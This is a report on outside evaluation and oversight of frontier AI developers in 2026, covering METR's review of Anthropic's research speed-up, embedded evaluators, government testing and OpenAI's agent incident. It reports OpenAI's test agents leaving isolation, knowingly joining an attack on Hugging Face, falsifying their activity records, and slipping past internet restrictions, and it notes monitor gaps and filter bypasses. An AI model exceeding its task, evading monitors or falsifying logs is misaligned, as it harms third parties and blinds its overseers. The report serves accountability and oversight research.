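Anthropic had a redaction right, a contractual power to remove any non-public information from METR's published report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including much of the detail on possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had used the redaction right and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, which they did.

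According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. McCandlish defended these redactions at greater length in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving Anthropic's speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would make the danger worse.

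His second reason is serious, because a document that explains how to accelerate AI research could itself accelerate it. But it supports the same redactions as the commercial reason, so a reader can't tell which mattered more. METR says that people now have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Redactions don't always have this effect. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies removed almost nothing important to the conclusions, apart from what the report itself points out.

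McCandlish also said that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions. But nobody outside Anthropic and METR can run the equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks on the report without access to the same data.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In September, the document published with Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz. Six weeks later, METR estimated it at about 2 times.

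These numbers partly measure different things, so the difference between them is not entirely a disagreement. The August statement compares Anthropic's current pace with the pace it would have without AI, while METR's main estimate compares the current pace with Anthropic's past pace. The two comparisons give the same result only if nothing except AI has changed since then.

METR's tentative estimate of 80 per cent could reconcile the August denial with the September figure. Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra unit, the company would make 1.2 units without it. Anthropic would then be moving twice as fast as in the past, but only about 1.7 times (2 / 1.2) as fast as it would without AI. The calculation is rough, because the causes may multiply each other's effects instead of adding up, and METR's range is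 wide enough to put either comparison above or below 2.

The policy's threshold requires a doubling on both comparisons. On these central figures, Anthropic has doubled its pace compared with the past, but not compared with what it would be without AI. Even the first doubling might not hold, because Anthropic may have progressed faster in an earlier period than in the one METR used. But the policy also counts a doubling that the company only expects, and METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration. Honest readers of the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

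METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. It disagrees about the automated R&D threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, wrote that the company appears to have crossed it.

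Anthropic had narrowed this threshold on 8 July, five weeks before METR began. Under the new wording, AI doesn't trigger the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI. The company said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". METR concluded that progress was speeding up, so the new wording gives Anthropic no obvious grounds to dismiss its finding. But the change shows how awkward it is for a company to define a warning threshold while approaching it, even with good reasons.

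Crossing the threshold wouldn't by itself require Anthropic to stop. It would have to delay only in the two situations described above, and an outside expert would have to review any Risk Report whose redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. The policy also lets Anthropic decide whether it has crossed the threshold, and NDTV reported that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later in November.

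McCandlish replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands relative to the policy.

The review at least opened Anthropic's judgement to challenge, which the company's own procedures had not done. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. It is much less clear whether METR's involvement has made the company more careful. Anthropic's public estimates of the speed-up rose between August and November, but its models were also improving, and there is no similar developer without an outside reviewer to compare it with.

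### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, while METR was still working on its assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its improvement of AI models. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to embedded assessment, in which a developer gives outside evaluators employee-like access to its internal systems, staff and documents. McCandlish says that METR's study of research speed began well before this pledge and is separate from it.

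The first partner Anthropic announced was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there is no settled way to fund them.

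Employee-like access for METR followed on 15 October, when the company published Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

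| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Narrow investigations, at present the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None named yet | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | METR | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier |

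METR's new terms are better than those for its study of research speed. Anthropic can't veto its findings about risks, incidents or company practices, and can remove only information in narrow categories agreed in advance. Outside pressure may have contributed to these terms. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

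Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's embedded team also works apart from its colleagues, so that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. That could matter more than access to any particular database. At Cruise, more than a hundred employees knew what had happened to the pedestrian, and an evaluator working among them would probably have heard about it quickly.

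Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiner or ask her to leave, but Anthropic chose METR, as Gujarat's plants once chose their auditors. METR accepts no payment from developers, which removes the most obvious pressure to please them, but it depends on them for access and free use of their models. It could lose both if it published something Anthropic thought unfair.

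The new redaction terms will matter most when METR next reports on the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic gives computing power and training methods as examples of information it can't share publicly, and an explanation of why its research is accelerating would probably have to include both.

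## OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

On 12 September 2026, the day Anthropic committed to embedded assessment, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to his company too. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, was under more pressure than Anthropic to do this. In July, about 700 AI agents it was testing had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI's monitoring hadn't caught them. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser.) Outsiders have since worked inside OpenAI under several sets of terms, which affected what they could find and publish.

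### What the monitoring missed

Before the attack, outside testers mostly saw OpenAI's models and not its internal operations. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* (November 2025) describes independent tests of early versions of a model before release, on subjects such as deception and hacking. OpenAI relied on monitors to watch agents at work inside the company. Monitors are AI systems that read an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 per cent of traffic went unmonitored, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

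| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI begins to launch agents, eventually tens of thousands, on a test of hacking skill |
| 8 July | Some agents start to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another |
| 11 July | Agents begin the attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that someone has broken into its systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
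| 18 August | OpenAI says that it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |

The dates of the agents' activity come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the discovery, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) covers the pause.

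Hugging Face told the public about the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. OpenAI made the connection about nine days after the attack began and twelve days after the agents began sending messages they weren't supposed to be able to send. By then, many of the agents had stopped running. METR doesn't know why so many stopped early on 12 July.

Charnock and colleagues explain that the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on these hacking tests. If they had, they would probably have found a lot. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task but joined it anyway. A monitor could still have missed some of this, because agents had learned to falsify parts of their own activity records. The investigators found small falsifications in about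 7 per cent of the records they examined.

The figure of 0.1 per cent was not very reassuring because it gave all traffic equal weight. A company might run a million agent sessions a month and monitor all but 1,000 of them. If those 1,000 are a random sample, the company will soon see an agent that misbehaves regularly. But if they are all hacking tests, the company is not monitoring the sessions in which an agent is most likely to attack something.

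OpenAI arguably should have known that a test in which thousands of agents try to break into software needed a monitor. But whether this gap was an honest mistake or neglect also depends on who knew that the monitors were off and whether anyone objected, which an outsider can't learn from the agents' records.

OpenAI later extended its monitoring requirements to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools. The company said the incident had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it had a strong commercial reason to prevent another one. But in late September, it again paused training of its newest models after its agents misbehaved on US government websites. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* counts this as the second pause in three months. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI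 models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September, which would mean the changes made over the summer hadn't fixed every weakness.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher planned to spend two days at the company at the end of July, but ended up spending six days there over three visits. They returned on 5 and 6 August to ask how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them and to run more experiments. After they pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI offered them a fuller set, so they came back on 15 and 16 August. If they had kept to the original two days, they would have had to base their conclusions on the incomplete data.

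The investigators read the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Three people could not analyse that much material themselves, so they used AI agents for most of it, although METR describes those agents as often unreliable. About 10 per cent of the activity was missing from the records. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect data from the relevant infrastructure.

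OpenAI also set the scope, giving the investigators seven questions and letting them examine the period from 26 June to 13 July. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they couldn't check it. Their work provides good evidence about what the agents did, but much less about whether people at OpenAI had neglected anything.

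OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The removals seem to have done little damage. The investigators were allowed to say how important the removals were, and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they point out in the report. For example, OpenAI let them quote only 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others.

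METR accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models but, as usual, no payment. While drafting the report and negotiating redactions, its staff were aware that harsh findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admit, with unusual frankness, that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and there's no particular reason to doubt them.

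A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. They wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes in the United States. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposes that future investigators also trace misbehaviour back to the training that may have caused it and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

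### A separate review of the monitors

METR and Redwood also began a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring on 21 July, the day after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. The two projects overlapped but addressed different questions.

| | Investigation of the attack | Pilot review of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | 21 July to 11 August |
| Staff | Two from METR, one from Redwood | One from each |
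| Main question | What did the agents do, and why? | How much agent activity does OpenAI monitor, and could agents avoid it? |
| Access | Agents' messages and activity records, answers from staff | Internal code and documents, some technical staff |
| Publication | Detailed report on 26 August | Broad summary on 22 October |
| Redactions | Investigators could say how much they mattered | Reviewers could not disclose them independently |
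| OpenAI's fixes | Outside the scope | Not verified |

CNA reported that the reviewers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood have not checked this. Although OpenAI said the findings had helped, it was already expanding its monitoring during the review, so it's hard to tell how many improvements it would have made without the reviewers.

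The reviewers also estimated that about 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. That leaves 6 to 25 per cent ineligible, at least 60 times the 0.1 per cent that OpenAI had reported as unmonitored. The two figures may cover different kinds of traffic, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI's number was false. But a reader who had seen only OpenAI's figure would have had no reason to suspect gaps of this size, and the reviewers needed access to the company's code to estimate them.

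In return for that access, OpenAI kept close control of the review. Its staff accompanied the two reviewers on site, and the reviewers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future reviews.

A 61-page report might help OpenAI's board decide whether the weaknesses resulted from mistakes or neglect. The main benefit to the public is that some of the weaknesses are probably gone, but the public has to trust OpenAI on this until someone tests the fixes.

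### The employees who talked to METR

On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people. It told the news agency AFP that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

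Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the attack. He wrote on 8 October that the only reason the company had given him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it had told him this in conversation, without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) recounts that he took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied doing. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

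OpenAI replied the next day that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders said an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. They added that the company forgives good-faith mistakes and was still committed to bringing in outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no further detail about what the three had done.

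Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect. The three researchers have an obvious interest in their own version, and they may not know everything the company found. But the effect on their former colleagues could be much the same either way. An engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing it herself, so her safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible.

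That matters because staff can tell an evaluator things that the code doesn't show. Code can show that a monitor was switched off, but the people who run the monitor know whether that was deliberate and what they were told when they complained. Staff can also point to problems an evaluator wouldn't think to look for.

A developer has reasons to set rules for these conversations. Employees may accidentally reveal trade secrets or pass on false rumours. Charnock and colleagues also warn that an evaluator's presence can make staff censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluator can't see. A clear written rule about what staff may share would help with both problems, but punishing people for breaking a rule they didn't understand would probably make them more guarded around evaluators.

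### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. It linked them to its commitments under the White House accord on AI, a voluntary agreement from September, and the announcement came in the same week that California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assignments:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
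- METR will look for unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. A second assessment will cover monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether trained models do what they should.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and correct problems.

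These are useful subjects. METR might be able to use its second assessment to check whether OpenAI fixed the weaknesses from the summer, although the two sides have only a preliminary agreement on it so far. METR can also set its own priorities within its chosen training run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised in September.

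Apollo has published the most detailed terms, and they show how much an assessor's position can differ from an employee's. The assessment covers four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests do not elicit this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo has access only to agreed models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

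The restrictions on staff access are tighter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

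OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not solely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is better than in the summer's pilot review, where the reviewers couldn't independently disclose redactions.

Six Apollo researchers will work at OpenAI for four months, far longer than METR and Redwood's six days. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised evaluators ongoing access.

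Goodfire's role is harder to compare with external verification because its main readers are OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but a company that a developer might want to buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, so readers should know about OpenAI's interest when they judge Goodfire's findings.

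### Whether the terms are good enough

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff often discuss problems long before anyone writes a formal report. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

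OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

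Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different kinds of access. Apollo can test unreleased models and examine training records, which outside evaluators have rarely been able to do. For studying how a model behaves, that may be more useful than a year of reading staff messages. But Altman used the term "employee-like", and few employees need permission to talk to a colleague. The lack of an industry standard is a reason for OpenAI to start with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why the company promised more than the pilot provides, especially since Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier.

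The companies' worry about secrets is reasonable too. Reuters reported in October that AI developers feared evaluators would take proprietary information to competitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should have to wait before joining a rival, as some bank examiners must before working for a bank they supervised. With a strict enough waiting period, evaluators could be less of a risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

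### Seven questions that decide what an assessor can find

In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before an embedded assessment. The answers affect the search for neglect, as a hypothetical case shows. The head of a testing team switches off the monitor for one kind of test because it slows the work. Two engineers object on the company's messaging system, and she replies that she will switch it back on after the launch.

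| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | How worse terms could hide the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of agents, the restrictions on them, and whether models behave as intended | Evaluators look at a different model and never see the test |
| How do they gather information? | The same access to systems, people and documents as staff who do similar work | They find that the monitor was off, but not that anyone objected |
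| How long do they stay? | Continuously | They run out of time before they can follow up an odd gap in the records |
| When do they assess? | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | The team head switches the monitor on before a visit she knows about |
| What terms protect both sides? | Agreed access, security rules, independence and legal protection | Evaluators who want another invitation describe the gap as a technical oversight |
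| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every three months, with narrow redactions | The public learns only that a review took place |
| Who hears about serious findings? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body | The finding goes to a manager who wanted the launch |

Evaluators first need the right scope, since no amount of access will help if they aren't allowed to look at the right test. After that, access to people and their messages probably matters most for identifying neglect. Evaluators with access to the monitoring system could find the gap by sending test traffic through it, but without the engineers or their messages, the gap would look like a mistake, and the team head would have every reason to say it was one.

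Under Apollo's terms, the missing monitor might come up under the claim that OpenAI could detect subversive reasoning, but only if the test involved an agreed model and took place in the agreed period. If the two engineers weren't on the approved list, they could still write to Apollo, but they would have to expect OpenAI to hear about it. If they were on the list and told Apollo everything, Apollo would need OpenAI's formal confirmation, or some other proof, to publish their account. Slack messages would be the obvious proof, but Apollo can't read them. If OpenAI declined to confirm the account, the public would learn that it had declined. That would still be useful, because a journalist or legislator could ask what the company had refused to confirm.

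These terms increase the probability that the team head is caught, p in the deterrence formula, but perhaps not by much. That probability would rise further if the evaluators could read the messages in which her engineers objected. Her loss if she is caught, L, depends on whether the finding reaches the board or only her manager.

Extra access doesn't solve the problem of timing. A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators is more likely to do so when it expects good news. A fixed schedule removes that choice but gives the head of the team time to prepare. Surprise visits would catch her unprepared, as they do in food hygiene and nuclear inspections, but OpenAI would need to arrange devices, security and staff time at short notice. Permanent evaluators avoid most of these problems because they are always present, but they may become friendly with the people they examine. Charnock and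 colleagues suggest that the evaluators' coworkers who aren't based at the developer should review their findings.

Better terms could also make developers less willing to take part. An evaluator's notes may become evidence in a lawsuit. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, for example, a federal court ordered the company to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that lets evaluators in may face legal trouble that a more secretive competitor avoids. OpenAI is now being sued, so its lawyers have a particular reason to care about what is written down and by whom. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing wouldn't reassure anyone.

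The same difficulty affects the last of the seven questions. If a board ignored a serious finding, Charnock and colleagues would want evaluators to take it to a government body, which might have the power to investigate or order a repair. But they concede this will be hard to arrange while a developer can refuse to let the evaluators in.

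## Tests of frontier models by government institutes and a rival developer

Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test frontier models, often before the public can use them. They can draw on more knowledge of weapons and intelligence work than most private evaluators, but for most of their short history they had no say over whether a model was released. In June 2026, the US government became more forceful. Anthropic withdrew its two newest models for 19 days after a government order, and OpenAI held back a model at the government's request.

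### Access, time and who sees the results

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it did most of its publicly known work as CAISI.

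The first US agreements covered new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Later that year, the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model for a limited period and gave the company their findings before its release, NIST reported. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can measure what someone could do after getting past them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can be classified.

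The time testers get varies widely. The UK institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards for about three months in 2025. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, agencies are to set a classified threshold for hacking ability, and developers can give the government up to 30 days of early access to models above it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Private testers often get less. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio had four working days to test OpenAI's Astra model, although 20 are often necessary according to a standard that several evaluators have adopted.

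The developer and the government see the test results, while the public sees only what either chooses to publish. The public now sees less in the United States, where CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). CAISI has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could soften its findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more influence and money.

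The rules for testing are also hard to find out. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finished its voluntary framework on 3 August but did not disclose the text, the measures or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

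Formally, the developer decides whether to release a model. The executive order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

### Which findings led to changes

| Date | Tester and system | What the tester found | What changed | Did anyone check the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to August 2025 | UK institute, OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | More than a dozen weaknesses | OpenAI changed its filters, product settings and enforcement | Yes, the institute tested again after each round of changes |
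| July 2025 | CAISI, ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user | Two weaknesses that could let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites | OpenAI fixed them within one business day | OpenAI mentions no retest |
| Up to September 2025 | Both institutes, Anthropic's filters | Several ways past the filters, before and after release | Anthropic patched some and redesigned its safeguards because of another | The institutes received newer versions, but Anthropic gives no results for individual fixes |
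| June 2026 | Amazon researchers, Claude Fable 5 | A way to get help with software flaws that the filters should have blocked | Anthropic suspended the model and trained a new filter | Yes, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards |
| June 2026 | US government, GPT-5.6 | No specific flaw made public | OpenAI limited the release to selected partners for 13 days | There was no known fix to check |

The 2025 cases come from two accounts published on the same day, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). NIST confirmed that CAISI's work had led to concrete improvements, and the UK AI Security Institute welcomed the accounts. Both referred readers to the companies for details, so most of what the public knows about these repairs comes from the companies that made them.

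The published accounts are clearer about the weaknesses testers found than about whether developers fixed them. OpenAI says that some of the UK institute's reports led to changes, but not how many led to no changes. Anthropic was still working on the most recent weakness when it published its account. The ChatGPT Agent case is the clearest example of a quick repair. However, although CAISI had also had early access, it found those weaknesses in the released product, when customers were already using the flawed version.

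The work on biological misuse is the best evidence that testing made a system safer, because the same testers later checked whether the changes worked. OpenAI says the UK institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. The institute's testers could still get past them, but only with sophisticated methods that triggered many alerts, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. Unlike a real attacker, the testers also knew how the safeguards worked and were exempt from OpenAI's account bans.

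None of this shows that the tests deterred neglect. The companies seem not to have known about these weaknesses, and they had good reasons to repair them, since no developer wants strangers impersonating its customers online. But once a developer has read an institute's report, it knows about the weakness, and leaving it open to meet a launch date would be neglect. If the report stays private, nobody outside the company and the government will find out about that neglect. The chance of detection, p in the deterrence formula, rises only if the institute checks again, and the loss, L, rises only if somebody acts on what the institute finds.

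### Two models held back in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners. Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Claude, found a way past Fable 5's filters, and its report reached the US government. On 12 June, the government banned foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to it the next day.

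Anthropic says its new filter blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming work, a drawback The Decoder noted as well. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is less clear what the suspension achieved.

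Anthropic argues that the flaw was minor. It says that several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and that all the models it tested could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it lost 19 days of sales, but other researchers could repeat most of the comparison because it used public models.

Like the loss of Cruise's permits, the suspension was a heavy penalty, though not a fine. But it deters neglect poorly if a careful company can suffer the same loss as a careless one. Anthropic says that probably no model can be made completely resistant to such methods. A developer that expects to be punished whenever someone finds such a method might invest more in safeguards, but it might also become less eager to have outsiders look for them.

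An agreed measure of severity would help with this. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a draft scale that rates flaws from zero to three on four criteria, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The most important criterion is how much the flaw lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools allow. On Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 flaw would score zero on that criterion. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

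OpenAI's delay had less to do with any known flaw. TechSpot (2026) cites a report that two White House offices had raised concerns about GPT-5.6 and that the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to look for threats. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this becoming the normal procedure because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. Quartz (2026) reported that the public release began on 9 July, after the administration approved it. The process was voluntary, but the request came while Anthropic's model was still suspended, so OpenAI probably didn't feel entirely free to refuse.

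### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models. They used the same interface as paying software developers, with some outer filters relaxed, and published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes OpenAI's.

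Anthropic mainly looked at how models behave in long, difficult situations. It had a Claude model play the user in more than a thousand invented conversations with each model, and another Claude model score the results, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or going along with them too readily, sometimes even when they seemed delusional.

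In OpenAI's tests, Claude models were very good at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to bypass their training. They refused to answer up to 70 per cent of difficult factual questions. OpenAI's models answered more often but made up more facts.

Both companies warned against treating the results as a ranking. OpenAI's staff had developed some of the attacks against their own models and then replayed them against Claude, which may have different weaknesses. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the software's tools in about 6 per cent of conversations. In one of OpenAI's tests, Claude appeared to do worse than o3 until the researchers allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes.

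Competitors have a reason to make each other look bad, so the most credible findings from Anthropic and OpenAI's tests of each other's models are those in which the tester's own models did worse. Anthropic praised o3, and OpenAI reported that Claude had beaten its models at following instructions. But companies that grade each other also have a reason to be lenient, and each saw the other's results before publication, though there is no sign that either softened its findings.

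A rival's staff already know how to test such models, and they may try things that the developer didn't think of. But each company tested only models that customers could buy, with relaxed filters. Anthropic couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Neither company examined the other's unreleased models, its training or whether its staff followed its safety rules, and a developer seems unlikely to show those to its closest competitor.

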